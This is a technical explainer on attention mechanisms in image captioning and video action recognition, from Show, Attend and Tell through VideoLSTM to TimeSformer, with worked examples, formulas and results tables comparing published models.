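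When captioning a new image, the model uses each word it chooses as input for choosing the next, as Show and Tell did. During training, it instead receives the correct previous word from the human caption. Sadler (2020) calls this technique teacher forcing in *Spatial Attention as an Interface for Image Captioning Models*, a master's thesis that rebuilds this model. Sadler also points out that if the model always takes the most probable word, it produces the same caption each time for the same image. Therefore, if an experimenter alters the attention weights and the caption changes, the alteration must have caused the change.

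### Before the first word

The first set of weights needs a hidden state, and at that point the model has no words to build one from. It computes the starting hidden state h₀ and the starting memory c₀ from the plain average of all 196 region vectors, using a separate small network for each:

h₀ = p((a₁ + … + a₁₉₆) / 196)

c₀ = q((a₁ + … + a₁₉₆) / 196)

In the four-region example, the plain average is (0.5, 0.25), the same vector soft attention would produce with equal weights. The model therefore begins with a rough summary of the whole picture. If that summary suggests a dog and grass, the first hidden state can already lead the scoring network to favour regions with fur.

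The starting state also gives the decoder information about the image that never passes through the attention weights. The memory cell can carry the gist of the scene from c₀ to any later word. Vinyals and colleagues relied on this route alone, feeding the image in once at the start, and Xu and colleagues kept a version of it alongside attention. A caption may therefore mention grass because the starting state indicated it, even if no attention map is bright over the grass.

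### The coverage penalty

Training minimises the negative log probability of the correct caption. Xu and colleagues trained on batches of 64 captions of the same length, which saved computation on padding short sentences. On COCO, training the soft model took less than three days on one graphics processor. They chose when to stop training by BLEU on a separate set of images, because late in training the probability of the correct captions and the BLEU score were no longer correlated.

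The softmax makes the weights of each step sum to 1, but nothing in it limits the total that a region collects over all the steps, so the decoder could neglect parts of the image. To discourage this, Xu and colleagues added a second term to the quantity that training minimises. With C words in the caption, the total is

L = −log p(y | a) + λ Σᵢ (1 − Σₜ αₜᵢ)²,

where the inner sum runs over the C words, the outer sum runs over the 196 regions, and λ sets the strength of the penalty. A region whose weights add up to exactly 1 over the caption costs nothing, and any other total costs the square of the difference.

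Xu and colleagues called this doubly stochastic regularization. In a doubly stochastic table, every row and every column sums to 1, which is possible only if the table is square. An attention table has 196 columns but only one row per word. Each row sums to 1, so the weights for a ten-word caption total 10. For every column to sum to 1 as well, the weights would have to total 196, so the penalty can't reach zero unless the caption is 196 words long.

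What the penalty does instead follows from expanding the square. Write sᵢ for the total weight of region i. The totals add up to C, so

Σᵢ (1 − sᵢ)² = 196 − 2C + Σᵢ sᵢ².

For a given caption, 196 and 2C are fixed, so training can lower the penalty only by reducing the sum of the squared totals. That sum is smallest when every region has the same total. For a ten-word caption, the penalty before multiplication by λ is as follows.

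| Where the weight of ten words goes | Total weight per region | Penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Evenly over all 196 regions at every step | 0.05 everywhere | 176.5 |
| All on one region per word, a different region each time | 1 in ten regions, 0 in the rest | 186 |
| All on the same region for every word | 10 in one region, 0 in the rest | 276 |

Xu and colleagues wrote the rule for a general target and set it to 1, but the choice of target does not affect the weights because it changes only the fixed part of the sum. In effect, the penalty discourages uneven totals.

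The model can reduce this penalty by spreading its attention weights out or by moving them between words. In the frisbee example, the weights for "dog" and "frisbee" together give a penalty of 1.30. Using the "dog" weights for both words would have given 1.75, and equal weights throughout would have given 1.00. So training causes part of the movement in these maps. The penalty does not depend on objects or words, and it would favour a map that moved at random over one that stayed on the dog.

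How much this matters depends on λ. Sadler drew maps for models with λ at 0.001, 0.005 and 0.01. With 0.005 in the formula above, the gap of 90 between the fixed and the moving map adds 0.45 to the loss. Raising the probability of a single word from 0.20 to 0.31 would lower the loss by about as much. At that strength, the model can keep its weight on one region when this clearly helps it predict words. When the choice of region makes little difference to the words, the penalty can determine where the weight goes.

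Xu and colleagues reported that the penalty improved their scores and made the captions more descriptive. Others who borrowed the idea had mixed results. *Temporal Attention Model for Neural Machine Translation* (2016) reports that the penalty did no better than the baseline in translation. *Image Captioning with Semantic Attention* (2016) presents a model that attends to a list of words detected in the image, such as "vase" and "sink", and uses a penalty with two terms. One penalises too much total attention to any single word over the sentence, much as the sum of squares does for regions. The other penalises attention spread over several words at the same step. Xu and colleagues had no second term, so only training to predict words kept their maps from blurring.

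The clearest evidence of how the penalty affects the maps comes from video. In *Action Recognition Using Visual Attention*, Sharma, Kiros and Salakhutdinov (2015) trained a soft attention model to name the action in a clip and set λ to 0, 1 and 10. Without the penalty, the model tended to stay on a few locations. At 1 the weight moved around more, and at 10 it spread over the whole frame, coming close to a plain average. The scores fell with each increase in λ on all three sets of clips. In this task, though, the right answer is the same at every step, so the model gains little by shifting its weight. A caption names different things at different words, so the penalty probably accounts for less of the movement there.

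## How does hard attention differ, and did either kind improve captions?

Hard attention treats the 196 weights as probabilities and, for each word, passes on the vector of a single region drawn at random.

In the frisbee example, the weights for "dog" were 0.61, 0.22, 0.08 and 0.08, and soft attention turned them into the context vector (0.69, 0.22). Hard attention draws one region and gives (1, 0) for the dog's head or back, (0, 1) for the frisbee and (0, 0) for the sky. Over many draws these vectors average out to (0.69, 0.22), so the soft context vector is the expected value of the hard one. Each hard vector leaves out the other regions, but about three times in ten it contains nothing about fur.

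### Training through a random choice

The probability of a caption now depends on which regions the model draws. If r is the sequence of drawn regions, one per word, then

log p(y | a) = log Σᵣ p(r | a) p(y | r, a),

where the sum runs over every possible sequence. A ten-word caption has 196¹⁰ of them, about 8 × 10²², which is far too many to add up. Xu and colleagues therefore maximised a quantity that is never larger than the one they wanted:

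F = Σᵣ p(r | a) log p(y | r, a) ≤ log p(y | a).

The inequality holds because the logarithm curve flattens as it rises, so an average of logarithms can't exceed the logarithm of the average. Suppose the model has one word to produce and draws either the frisbee or the sky, with equal probability. The correct word has a probability of 0.8 if the model draws the frisbee and 0.02 if it draws the sky. The true probability of the word is the average, 0.41. F is the average of the logarithms, −0.22 and −3.91, which is −2.07, the logarithm of 0.13. F equals the logarithm of the true probability only if every region the model might draw gives the word the same probability.

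The parameters affect F in two ways, because they determine both the words and the draws. The product rule, with the identity ∇p = p ∇log p, gives

∇F = Σᵣ p(r | a) [∇ log p(y | r, a) + log p(y | r, a) ∇ log p(r | a)].

The gradient is again an average over draws, so a few sampled sequences are enough to estimate it. Ordinary backpropagation computes the term ∇ log p(y | r, a), with the drawn regions held fixed. The other term comes from REINFORCE, the rule that also trained RAM's location network. Here the reward is the log probability of the correct caption.

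If the model draws region i, REINFORCE changes that region's score in proportion to the reward times (1 − αᵢ), and the score of every other region j in proportion to minus the reward times αⱼ. In soft attention, the signal for each region depends on what its vector contains. REINFORCE uses a single reward for the whole draw, which also reflects the difficulty of the caption and which regions the other nine draws happened to pick. Its gradient estimates are therefore correct on average but very noisy.

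Xu and colleagues used three devices to steady them. One is a baseline b, a running average of past rewards, which they subtract from the reward. For each new batch of captions,

b ← 0.9 b + 0.1 log p(y | r, a).

A ten-word caption in which every word has a probability of 0.3 gets a reward of about −12. All rewards are negative, so without a baseline REINFORCE would push down the probability of every sequence it drew, and good sequences would gain only because bad ones were pushed down more. With a baseline of −12, a sequence that earns −10 becomes more likely and one that earns −14 becomes less likely. Subtracting a constant doesn't change the average gradient estimate, because ∇ log p(r | a) averages to the gradient of the total probability, which is zero because the total is always 1.

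Another technique adds the entropy of the weights to the objective. The model can be rewarded only for regions it draws, so it could settle early on a few and never draw the others. The entropy term prevents this because entropy is highest when all regions have equal weight.

Finally, for a random half of the images, Xu and colleagues replaced the drawn region with its expected value, the weighted average. Their hard model thus spent half of its training as a soft one. The complete update for a sampled sequence is

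∇ log p(y | r, a) + λ₁ (log p(y | r, a) − b) ∇ log p(r | a) + λ₂ ∇H,

where H is the entropy, and λ₁ and λ₂ are strengths that they chose by testing on held-out data.

Ba, Salakhutdinov and colleagues argued in *Learning Wake-Sleep Recurrent Attention Models* (2015) that the lower bound itself causes some of the noise. A draw that gives the correct answer a probability of 0.01 counts as much worse than one that gives it 0.02, although both have probably missed the relevant part of the image. They averaged the probabilities of several draws before taking the logarithm. In the frisbee example, two draws would raise the bound from 0.13 to 0.23. They also trained a second network, which received the correct answer, to suggest good regions during training. On Flickr8k their method trained faster than the one Xu and colleagues used. Its captions were about as good, with a BLEU-4 of 17.8 against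 17.2 and a slightly lower score for single words, so the noise apparently slowed training more than it harmed the captions.

### Soft attention as an approximation

Xu and colleagues also argued that soft attention approximates the average over all the hard choices. The soft model runs once, on the average region vector, while the hard model's true word probability is the average of the results of running it separately on each region. The two would be equal if every step after the context vector were linear, so their argument addresses the nonlinear steps.

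The output layer adds up contributions from the previous word, the hidden state and the context vector to score each word, then applies a softmax to turn the scores into probabilities. If the sum is linear in the context vector, averaging the region vectors also averages the word scores. The softmax of the averaged scores equals the geometric mean of the word probabilities each region would produce separately, rescaled to sum to 1. Xu and colleagues cite work on dropout, a training technique that randomly switches off parts of a network, to support the claim that this rescaled geometric mean is close to the ordinary average.

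The approximation is generally worse when the regions disagree more, which is also when the choice of region matters most. In a vocabulary of two words, if one region gives the correct word a probability of 0.5 and another gives it 0.4, the ordinary average and the soft result are both 0.45 to two decimals. With 0.8 and 0.02, the average is 0.41 but the soft result is only 0.22. The soft result can also be too high. With 0.9 and 0.2, it is 0.60 and the average is 0.55.

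Approximating the hidden state adds another error. Xu and colleagues treat it as a linear function of the context vector followed by a tanh, and approximate the tanh as linear near its average input. In their equations, the context vector also enters the LSTM's three gates, which multiply other quantities, so this approximation is rougher than their description suggests. The argument also covers only a single word, while the LSTM passes its averaged memory on to every later word.

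### The scores

The table gives the COCO results that Xu and colleagues reported. The log-bilinear model, by Kiros and colleagues, is an earlier captioning network without attention.

| Model | Attention | BLEU-4 | METEOR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Log-bilinear | none | 24.3 | 20.03 |
| Show and Tell | none | 24.6 | not given |
| Xu and colleagues, soft | soft | 24.3 | 23.90 |
| Xu and colleagues, hard | hard | 25.0 | 23.04 |

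On BLEU-4, soft attention tied with the log-bilinear model, and hard attention beat it by 0.7 points. Show and Tell scored between the two attention models, but that score is for several models combined, tested on different images, and its own paper reports 27.7. The attention models' lead over the log-bilinear model looks much larger on METEOR, but Xu and colleagues guessed that it came from their regularisation and from using an earlier layer of the convolutional network. The METEOR score in Show and Tell's own paper, 23.7, was nearly as high as the soft model's.

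Attention did better on the small datasets. On Flickr8k, BLEU-4 was 17.7 for the log-bilinear model, 19.5 for soft attention and 21.3 for hard attention, and METEOR rose in the same order.

The table doesn't include the same model without attention. The log-bilinear model has a different decoder, so a gain over it could come from the LSTM rather than from attention. Soft and hard attention aren't cleanly comparable either, because Xu and colleagues describe the gate and the coverage penalty only for the soft model.

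The scores also depend on details of training. In *Attention Correctness in Neural Image Captioning*, Liu, Mao and colleagues (2016) retrained the soft model, following the original description and the settings in the public code. On COCO, they got a BLEU-4 of 26.9 and a METEOR of 24.46. The two runs of the soft model differ by 2.6 BLEU-4 points, nearly four times the gap between soft and hard attention in the original table.

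The choice of convolutional network can matter as much as attention. The COCO test server scores everyone's captions on the same hidden images. *Knowing When to Look* (Lu, Xiong and colleagues, 2016) lists server BLEU-4 scores of 27.7 for hard attention and 30.9 for Google's Show and Tell, which has no attention. By then Google had moved Show and Tell to Inception-v3, a much newer network than the VGG network used with hard attention.

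### Taking attention out

Rennie, Marcheret and colleagues (2016), in *Self-critical Sequence Training for Image Captioning*, came closer to a fair test. All their models used the same convolutional network, ResNet-101, and a similar LSTM. Two models without attention received the image once, before the first word, one as a vector of 2,048 numbers and the other as a vector of 15,360 numbers from 13 layers. The attention model computed soft attention over a 14 by 14 feature map. The table shows the best of four training runs for each model. CIDEr, another score based on shared word sequences, gives less credit for sequences that are common across all captions and can exceed 100.

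| Model | BLEU-4 | CIDEr | CIDEr after further training |
|---|---|---|---|
| No attention, 2,048 numbers | 29.6 | 94.0 | 106.3 |
| No attention, 15,360 numbers | 30.0 | 96.1 | 106.6 |
| Soft attention | 31.3 | 101.3 | 111.4 |

The attention model scored about 7 CIDEr points higher than the model with the shorter vector, while the longer vector added only 2 points. The gain is real, but the test is imperfect because the attention model received image information at every word and the others received it only at the start. A model that received the plain average of the feature map at every word would have separated the effect of attention from the effect of seeing the image repeatedly. Vinyals and colleagues had found that repeating the image vector made captions worse, which makes it less likely that repetition explains the gain.

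The further training in the last column used REINFORCE to train the model's choice of words, not regions. The model sampled a caption and received its CIDEr score as the reward. The baseline was the score of the caption the model produced when it always took the most probable word. This training added 10 to 12 points, more than attention did.

Rennie and colleagues also tried photographs of objects in odd places, such as a boat on the side of a building. The models without attention produced captions about bicycles and scooters. After the CIDEr training, the attention models produced "a blue boat is sitting on the side of a building". Rennie and colleagues thought that attention models generalised better to such pictures, but supported this with examples rather than scores.

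A cleaner test of removing attention comes from a related task, answering questions about images. *Bottom-Up and Top-Down Attention for Image Captioning and Visual Question Answering* (Anderson, He and colleagues, 2017) averaged one network's feature map into a single vector, so there were no separate locations for attention to weight. Attention helped here too, raising accuracy from 56.3% with the single vector to 59.4% with a 7 by 7 map and 57.9% with a 14 by 14 map.

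### A visual sentinel

For words such as "of", the gate of Xu and colleagues only shrinks the context vector. Lu and colleagues gave the decoder something to use instead, a vector that they called the visual sentinel:

gₜ = σ(W xₜ + U hₜ₋₁)

uₜ = gₜ tanh(cₜ)

Here xₜ is the LSTM's input and cₜ its memory cell. The sentinel uₜ has the same form as the hidden state, so it is a second reading of the memory through a different gate. The model scores the sentinel alongside the regions and applies one softmax to all the scores. If γₜ is the sentinel's share, the decoder receives

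γₜ uₜ + (1 − γₜ) zₜ.

If four regions each score 0 and the sentinel scores 3, the sentinel gets 83% of the weight and each region gets 4%. The regions and the sentinel divide the same total weight, so the image's share depends on what the regions contain, which was not true of the earlier gate. Lu and colleagues also computed the scores from the current hidden state, which removes the one-word delay in Xu and colleagues' equations.

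Adding the sentinel to the model raised BLEU-4 on COCO from 30.4 to 33.2 and CIDEr from 102.9 to 108.5. On Flickr30k, it raised CIDEr from 49.3 to 53.1. Because nothing else changed, this is better evidence than anything in the 2015 table.

Lu and colleagues interpret 1 − γₜ as the probability that a word is grounded in the image. This probability was above 0.9 for words such as "red", "doughnuts" and "snowboard", and low for "of" and for "phone", which usually follows "cell". For "a", it tended to be high at the start of a caption and low in "on a table".

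The sentinel itself contains visual information, because it comes from the memory of an LSTM that received a summary vector of the whole image at every step. A low value therefore doesn't mean that the model used language alone.

### Attention over detected objects

A grid cell may cover half a frisbee, or a frisbee and some grass. Anderson and colleagues replaced the cells with boxes drawn around objects by an object detector, a network they trained on Visual Genome, a set of photographs in which people had labelled objects and their attributes. The detector proposed up to 100 boxes per image, each with a vector of 2,048 numbers, and soft attention weighted the boxes. The decoder had two LSTMs, one to compute the weights and one to produce the words.

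With the same decoder, replacing a 10 by 10 grid from ResNet-101 with the boxes raised CIDEr from 105.4 to 113.5 and BLEU-4 from 33.4 to 36.2. After further training to optimize CIDEr, the gain in CIDEr was about as large, from 111.1 to 120.1.

Anderson and colleagues credited the improvement to the boxes, arguing that objects are a more natural unit for attention than grid cells. But the experiment changed the network's training as well as the image regions. The box vectors came from a network trained to recognise 1,600 kinds of object and 400 attributes, while the grid vectors came from one trained only to classify whole photographs.

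Jiang, Misra and colleagues (2020), in *In Defense of Grid Features for Visual Question Answering*, separated the effect of the boxes from the effect of the training. They trained a detector on Visual Genome, then discarded the boxes and used a plain grid of features from the same kind of network. In captioning, the grid reached a CIDEr of 113.8 and the boxes 113.9, but the grid took 240 milliseconds per image and the boxes 1,101. In question answering, a grid from a network trained only on classification was 60.76% accurate. Larger input images raised this to 61.52%, and training on objects and attributes raised it to 64.37%, slightly above the 64.29% of the boxes. Most of the improvement that Anderson and colleagues found therefore came from better training of the image network, and attention worked about as well over grid cells as over objects.

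By 2020, according to Jiang and colleagues, researchers were training single models on images and text together, treating image regions and words as items in one sequence. General vision-language models can now write captions, among many other tasks. Most are transformers, which have many layers with several attention heads in each, so a word in their captions no longer has just one attention map.

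## How was soft attention applied to action recognition?

In action recognition, a model receives a short video clip and names what the people in it are doing, such as cycling or diving. A clip usually has one label throughout, so attention can help mainly by leaving out the parts of each frame that give little information about the action. Sharma and colleagues built their model for this task directly on the soft attention of Xu and colleagues.

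### One map per frame

For each frame, GoogLeNet, a convolutional network trained to classify photographs, produces a feature map of 7 by 7 by 1,024. That gives 49 region vectors of 1,024 numbers each. At step t, the model computes the attention weights and the context vector for frame t:

lₜᵢ = exp(Wᵢ · hₜ₋₁) / Σⱼ exp(Wⱼ · hₜ₋₁)

xₜ = Σᵢ lₜᵢ Xₜᵢ

Here Xₜᵢ is region vector i of frame t, hₜ₋₁ is the hidden state after the previous frame, and Wᵢ is a learned vector for location i. Sharma and colleagues call the first formula the location softmax.

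The region vectors appear only in the second formula. In the captioning model, a region's score depended on what was in the region. Here it depends only on the hidden state and the location, so the model computes the map for a frame before it processes that frame. If a ball enters the top right corner in frame 10, the weight on that corner can't reflect this until frame 11. At 30 frames per second this delay matters little, because neighbouring frames are almost identical.

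A more serious limitation is that the context vector contains no coordinates. If the attention map is concentrated on the left side of the frame and the context vector contains strong ball features, the LSTM can combine the two and keep the weight on the left. But if the ball features then fade, little in the context vector indicates which way the ball went, so the next map is partly a guess.

The context vector passes through three stacked LSTM layers, with hidden states of 512 or 1,024 numbers depending on the dataset. Sharma and colleagues tried one to five layers and found no significant difference. At every frame, a small network turns the layers' output into a probability for each action.

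The model processes 30 frames at a time, and each block starts one frame after the previous one. A three-second clip at 30 frames per second has 90 frames, which makes 61 overlapping blocks. The model averages the 30 predictions within each block, then averages the results over all blocks to get its final answer.

The LSTM's starting hidden state and memory come from the unweighted average of all the region vectors in all 30 frames. The map for frame 10 therefore depends partly on frame 10 itself, which contributes one thirtieth of that average. As in the captioning model, the average also gives the LSTM a summary of the scene that bypasses the attention weights.

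### The comparison with average pooling

Sharma and colleagues used three sets of clips. UCF-11 has 1,600 YouTube videos of 11 actions, HMDB-51 has 5,100 clips of 51 actions, and Hollywood2 has 1,707 film clips of 12 actions. Some Hollywood2 clips show several actions, so the score for that set is mean average precision (mAP). For each action, the model ranks the test clips by how strongly it predicts that action, and the score is high when the clips that show the action are near the top. mAP is the average of these scores over the 12 actions.

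The main baseline was the same LSTM with every region weighted equally. A second baseline took the largest value of each feature over the 49 regions, and a third classified each frame from the whole feature map without an LSTM.

| Model | UCF-11 (accuracy, %) | HMDB-51 (accuracy, %) | Hollywood2 (mAP, %) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole feature map, no LSTM | 82.37 | 33.46 | 34.62 |
| LSTM, average pooling | 82.56 | 40.52 | 43.19 |
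| LSTM, maximum pooling | 81.60 | 37.58 | 43.22 |
| LSTM, soft attention, λ = 0 | 84.96 | 41.31 | 43.91 |
| LSTM, soft attention, λ = 1 | 83.52 | 40.98 | 43.18 |
| LSTM, soft attention, λ = 10 | 81.44 | 39.87 | 42.92 |

This is a better-controlled test than Xu and colleagues' captioning table, because the attention model and the average-pooling model differ only in the weights. The attention model scored higher on all three datasets, by 2.4 points on UCF-11 (15 of the 625 test videos) and by less than one point on the others. Sharma and colleagues reported a single score per model, so we can't tell how much of the difference would remain after a second training run.

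The strength of the coverage penalty, λ, affected performance about as much as attention did. With λ = 1, the penalty cancelled the gain from attention on Hollywood2, and with λ = 10, the attention model performed worse than average pooling on all three datasets.

Motion information made a much bigger difference than soft attention did. Optical flow records how far and in which direction each pixel's content moves between consecutive frames. In 2014 Simonyan and Zisserman published a two-stream network, in which one convolutional network processes single frames and another processes optical flow. The single-frame network alone scored 40.5 on HMDB-51, slightly below the 41.3 of soft attention, but both streams together scored 59.4. Sharma and colleagues listed these figures and claimed only that their model was competitive with other deep networks that used no optical flow.

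A later rerun gives more reason to doubt the gain. In *VideoLSTM Convolves, Attends and Flows for Action Recognition*, Li, Gavves and colleagues (2016) implemented Sharma and colleagues' model as a baseline for their own. They tested this baseline on HMDB-51 and on UCF101, which has about 13,000 clips of 101 actions, once with ordinary frames as input and once with optical flow. The table gives accuracy in per cent.

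| Dataset and input | Convolutional network alone | With an LSTM | With an LSTM and soft attention |
|---|---|---|---|
| UCF101, ordinary frames | 77.4 | 77.5 | 77.0 |
| UCF101, optical flow | 75.2 | 78.3 | 79.5 |
| HMDB-51, ordinary frames | 42.2 | 41.3 | 40.9 |
| HMDB-51, optical flow | 41.8 | 46.0 | 49.2 |

With ordinary frames, soft attention did slightly worse than a plain LSTM, and on HMDB-51 both did worse than a model without an LSTM. With optical flow, attention added 1.2 points on UCF101 and 3.2 on HMDB-51. Li and colleagues pointed out that a single ordinary frame is often enough to recognize the action, and that the background, such as a pool or a golf course, helps to identify it. Optical flow contains much less information about the background, so the sequence of movements matters more.

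Li and colleagues gave their plain LSTM the output of a fully connected layer, whereas Sharma and colleagues used the average of the feature map, so the two comparisons differ slightly. Still, the result suggests that the benefit of soft attention on ordinary frames was small enough to depend on the details of the set-up.

### Attention over frames

A model can also weight the frames of a video instead of the regions of a frame. *Describing Videos by Exploiting Temporal Structure* (Yao, Torabi and colleagues, 2015) did this for video captioning. An earlier model had averaged the vectors of all frames into one, which mixes events from different moments. Yao and colleagues took 26 evenly spaced frames, used GoogLeNet to compute a vector of 1,024 numbers for each, and gave the decoder a new weighted average of these vectors at every word. They adapted the soft attention of Bahdanau and colleagues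 to score frames instead of words. They also tried adding motion features from a 3-D convolutional network, which has filters that span several frames as well as height and width. They had trained this network to recognise actions.

The experiments compared four versions of the model, with and without attention and motion features, on a dataset of 1,970 YouTube clips. Each version was tried with 50 random settings to keep the tuning fair. BLEU rose from 38.7 to 40.3 with attention and to 41.9 with attention and motion features. CIDEr rose from 44.8 to 48.0 with attention, to 50.9 with motion features alone, and to 51.7 with both. Attention clearly helped on BLEU, but on CIDEr it added less than one point once the model had motion features. On a second dataset, of film clips, every version failed, with BLEU below 1.

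Yao and colleagues hoped that attention would let the model exploit the order of events, but the scoring formula allows this only in a limited sense. A frame's score depends on its contents and the hidden state, but not on its position in the clip, so shuffling the 26 vectors would leave every context vector unchanged. The decoder can use one frame for "man" and another for "road", but the weights don't indicate which frame came first.

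Yeung, Russakovsky and colleagues (2015), in *Every Moment Counts*, used attention over frames to label every frame of a long video with all the actions in progress. They collected labels for 65 actions in about 400 videos, with 1.5 labels per frame on average. A basketball player can run, dribble and guard within a few seconds, and the label of one frame often depends on what has just happened. Their LSTM therefore received a weighted average of the latest 15 frames at each step, instead of only the current one.

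In experiments by Yeung and colleagues, a plain LSTM reached a mean average precision of 28.1. Giving it the equal-weight average of 15 frames raised this to 28.7, and replacing the equal weights with learned attention weights raised it to 29.1. Attention therefore added 0.4 points, less than the 0.6 gained from including more frames. Letting the model also revise its predictions for earlier frames after processing later ones raised the score to 29.7. Attention over the output predictions brought no noticeable improvement.

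Torabi and Sigal (2017), in *Action Classification and Highlighting in Videos*, attributed this small gain to the short window and to the choice of what to weight. Their LSTM received motion features from 192 frames, in 12 chunks of 16, and attended to a separate set of features from networks that recognised objects, scenes or actions in single frames. They reported gains of up to 8 percentage points on ActivityNet, a set of YouTube videos showing 203 activities. These gains don't measure the value of the attention weights alone, because the model also used longer sequences and additional features. Sampling the attended frames twice as densely made a negligible difference.

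### VideoLSTM: motion decides where the weight goes

Li and colleagues thought that Sharma and colleagues' model lost the layout of the frame and used no information about motion, so they designed VideoLSTM to correct both faults.

They first replaced the ordinary LSTM with a convolutional one. Its hidden state is a grid of 7 by 7 cells with 512 numbers each, and the gates come from small filters that slide over the grid. The attention map comes from the same kind of operation, applied to the current frame's feature map as well as the previous hidden state. Instead of adding up the weighted region vectors, the model multiplies each vector by its weight and leaves it in place:

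X̃ₜᵢ = lₜᵢ Xₜᵢ

This removes the delay in the location softmax because the weights now depend on the current frame's contents. It also keeps the position of a region with a high weight, which a weighted average discards.

They then added a second convolutional LSTM that processes optical flow. It only produces the attention map, which the first LSTM applies to the ordinary frames. On ordinary frames, accuracy on UCF101 rose from 77.0% for the model of Sharma and colleagues to 79.6% with convolutions, and to 79.9% when motion-based attention was added. On HMDB-51, the corresponding accuracies were 40.9%, 43.3% and 44.8%.

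Yan, Smith and colleagues (2017) made a similar change in *CHAM* and also found that convolutions helped. Accuracy rose from 70% to 72% on a small set of sports clips, and mean average precision rose from 73.7% to 75.5% on another. Adding a second LSTM layer, which skipped frames to cover longer movements, raised these scores to 74% and 76.4%. Neither test included a model without attention.

Li and colleagues combined VideoLSTM's predictions from ordinary frames and from optical flow, reaching 89.2% accuracy on UCF101 and 56.4% on HMDB-51. The original two-stream network had scored 87.0% and 59.4% without attention, though it was trained differently. Attention had therefore not given video models a clear lead in accuracy by 2016.

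VideoLSTM was more distinctive in locating actions, even though Li and colleagues had trained it only on the name of the action in each clip. They enlarged each attention map to the size of the frame, smoothed it, kept the pixels above a fixed brightness and drew a box around each connected patch. If a frame had several boxes, they chose the one that overlapped most with the box in the previous frame. They then smoothed the sequence of boxes over time, because the attention weight sometimes jumped to the background. In a long jump, for example, some of the weight falls on the running track because the track helps to identify the action.

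They tested this on 24 actions from UCF101 for which people had drawn the correct boxes. Most of these clips were already cut to the action, with the actor visible, which makes the task easier. A predicted box sequence counted as correct if its overlap with the correct one passed a threshold, and the test used several thresholds. VideoLSTM beat one method at two of the four thresholds reported for that method, beat another by about 10% at the only threshold available, and was competitive with a third. All three had trained on boxes drawn by people.

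When Li and colleagues applied the same procedure to the maps from Sharma and colleagues' model, it located far fewer of the actions. Smoothing over time improved the boxes from VideoLSTM but not those from the older model. Li and colleagues took this to mean that the older model's attention weight either stayed in one place or spread evenly over actor and background. Either would be unsurprising, since that model computes each map without using the contents of the frame. VideoLSTM's success is also partly due to optical flow, which marks moving people whether or not a network has learned to attend to them.

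### Attention as a way to pool a feature map

Girdhar and Ramanan (2017), in *Attentional Pooling for Action Recognition*, dropped the LSTM. Many image classifiers end by averaging the region vectors and computing a score for each class from the average. Girdhar and Ramanan replaced the average with a weighted one whose weights come from the same feature map. If xᵢ is the vector of region i, the score of class k is

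scoreₖ = Σᵢ (aₖ · xᵢ)(b · xᵢ).

The learned vector aₖ measures how much a region looks like evidence for class k, and the learned vector b, which all classes share, measures how much the region should count. Suppose one region shows a mug and three show bare wall. The mug region gives 2 points to "drinking", and each wall region gives 1 point to "painting a wall". Without weights, "painting a wall" scores 3 and "drinking" scores 2. If b gives the mug region a weight of 1 and each wall region a weight of 0.2, "drinking" scores 2 and "painting a wall" scores 0.6. The weights don't go through a softmax, so they can be negative.

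Girdhar and Ramanan derived the formula from second-order pooling, a method for telling similar categories apart, such as species of birds. It records how strongly each pair of features occurs together in the same region. With 2,048 features, this makes a table of about 4.2 million entries, and every class needs a weight for each entry. If X is the feature map with one region per row, the table is XᵀX. Restricting the weights of a class to the product of two vectors, a bᵀ, turns the score into

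aᵀ XᵀX b = (X a) · (X b),

which needs only 4,096 learned numbers and never builds the table. Each of the two factors on the right is a map with one number per region. Attention is in this sense a very cheap way of taking account of which features occur together.

Replacing average pooling in ResNet-101 with attention raised mean average precision from 26.2 to 30.3 on a set of photographs showing 393 kinds of activity, and from 30.2 to 35.0 on a set with 600 kinds of interaction between people and objects. Accuracy on single frames from HMDB-51 rose from 47.1% to 50.8%. Training the network to find the joints of the body as well concentrated the attention weights near the person and raised accuracy to 52.2%. This extra training helped little on photographs, where the subject is usually in the centre.

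More complex versions did no better. A separate b for each class lowered the score on the 393 activities from 30.3 to 27.9, apparently because the network overfitted. Using two pairs of maps instead of one gave 29.9, and using five gave 30.0.

On HMDB-51, attentional pooling did not help with frames of 224 pixels. The gain above came from enlarging the frames to 450 pixels, which gave a 14 by 14 feature map. On the 393 activities, attentional pooling also failed to help Inception-V2, whose score fell from 25.2 to 24.3. Girdhar and Ramanan explained that Inception networks shrink the image quickly in their early layers, so each region vector at the end can depend on nearly the whole image and the vectors become very similar. If the vectors were identical, soft attention would produce the same average whatever its weights. Sharma and colleagues used frames of 224 pixels and GoogLeNet, the first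 Inception network, so their region vectors may also have been too similar for attention to help much.

### Attention as a layer inside the video model

All these models apply attention once, after a convolutional network has finished. Wang, Girshick and colleagues (2017), in *Non-local Neural Networks*, put it inside the network instead. An ordinary filter combines values from neighbouring positions, so relating a ball in the first frame to the same ball in the last takes many layers. A non-local block relates all positions, in all frames, in one step:

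yᵢ = (1 / C) Σⱼ f(xᵢ, xⱼ) g(xⱼ)

zᵢ = W yᵢ + xᵢ

Here i and j are positions in space and time, f measures how strongly they are related, g is a learned transformation, and C rescales the sum. The block adds its result to the original vector xᵢ. If W starts at zero, the block changes nothing at first, so researchers can insert it into a network that is already trained.

This operation is the self-attention of the Transformer when f is the exponential of a product of two learned transformations and C is the sum of all the f values. Wang and colleagues also tried versions without a softmax and got similar results. They concluded that the gain came from linking distant positions rather than from the attention weights. One block raised accuracy by about one percentage point on Kinetics, a large set of YouTube clips. A feature map of 4 time steps by 14 by 14 positions has 784 positions, and each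 block computes a separate map of 784 weights for each position.

*Is Space-Time Attention All You Need for Video Understanding?* (Bertasius, Wang and Torresani, 2021) then replaced convolutions with self-attention in a video transformer called TimeSformer. The model cuts each frame into patches of 16 by 16 pixels, turns each patch into a vector that also encodes its place and time, and updates the vectors through a stack of self-attention layers. Eight frames of 224 by 224 pixels give 1,568 patches. If every patch attends to all the patches, each needs 1,569 comparisons, including one with an extra vector that the model uses to classify the clip. In the "divided" version, a patch attends first to the same place in other frames and then to other places in its own frame, which takes 206 comparisons.

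The table gives accuracy in per cent on two datasets. Kinetics-400 has 400 everyday activities, many of which can be recognised from a single frame. Something-Something V2 has 174 classes that differ mainly in how a person moves an object.

| Where a patch attends | Kinetics-400 | Something-Something V2 |
|---|---|---|
| Its own frame only | 76.9 | 36.6 |
| All frames, jointly | 77.4 | 58.5 |
| Time, then space | 78.0 | 59.5 |

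Attention across frames raised accuracy by about one point on Kinetics-400 and by almost 23 points on Something-Something V2. The small gains of the 2015 models are thus partly due to their test clips, since following movement helps a model little on a dataset where it can score well by recognising the scene.

Attention remains standard in video models, although researchers also combine it with other methods. For example, *PKS^4* (2026) inserts a state space model, which scans the patches in sequence, into an image transformer and tests it on the same two datasets.

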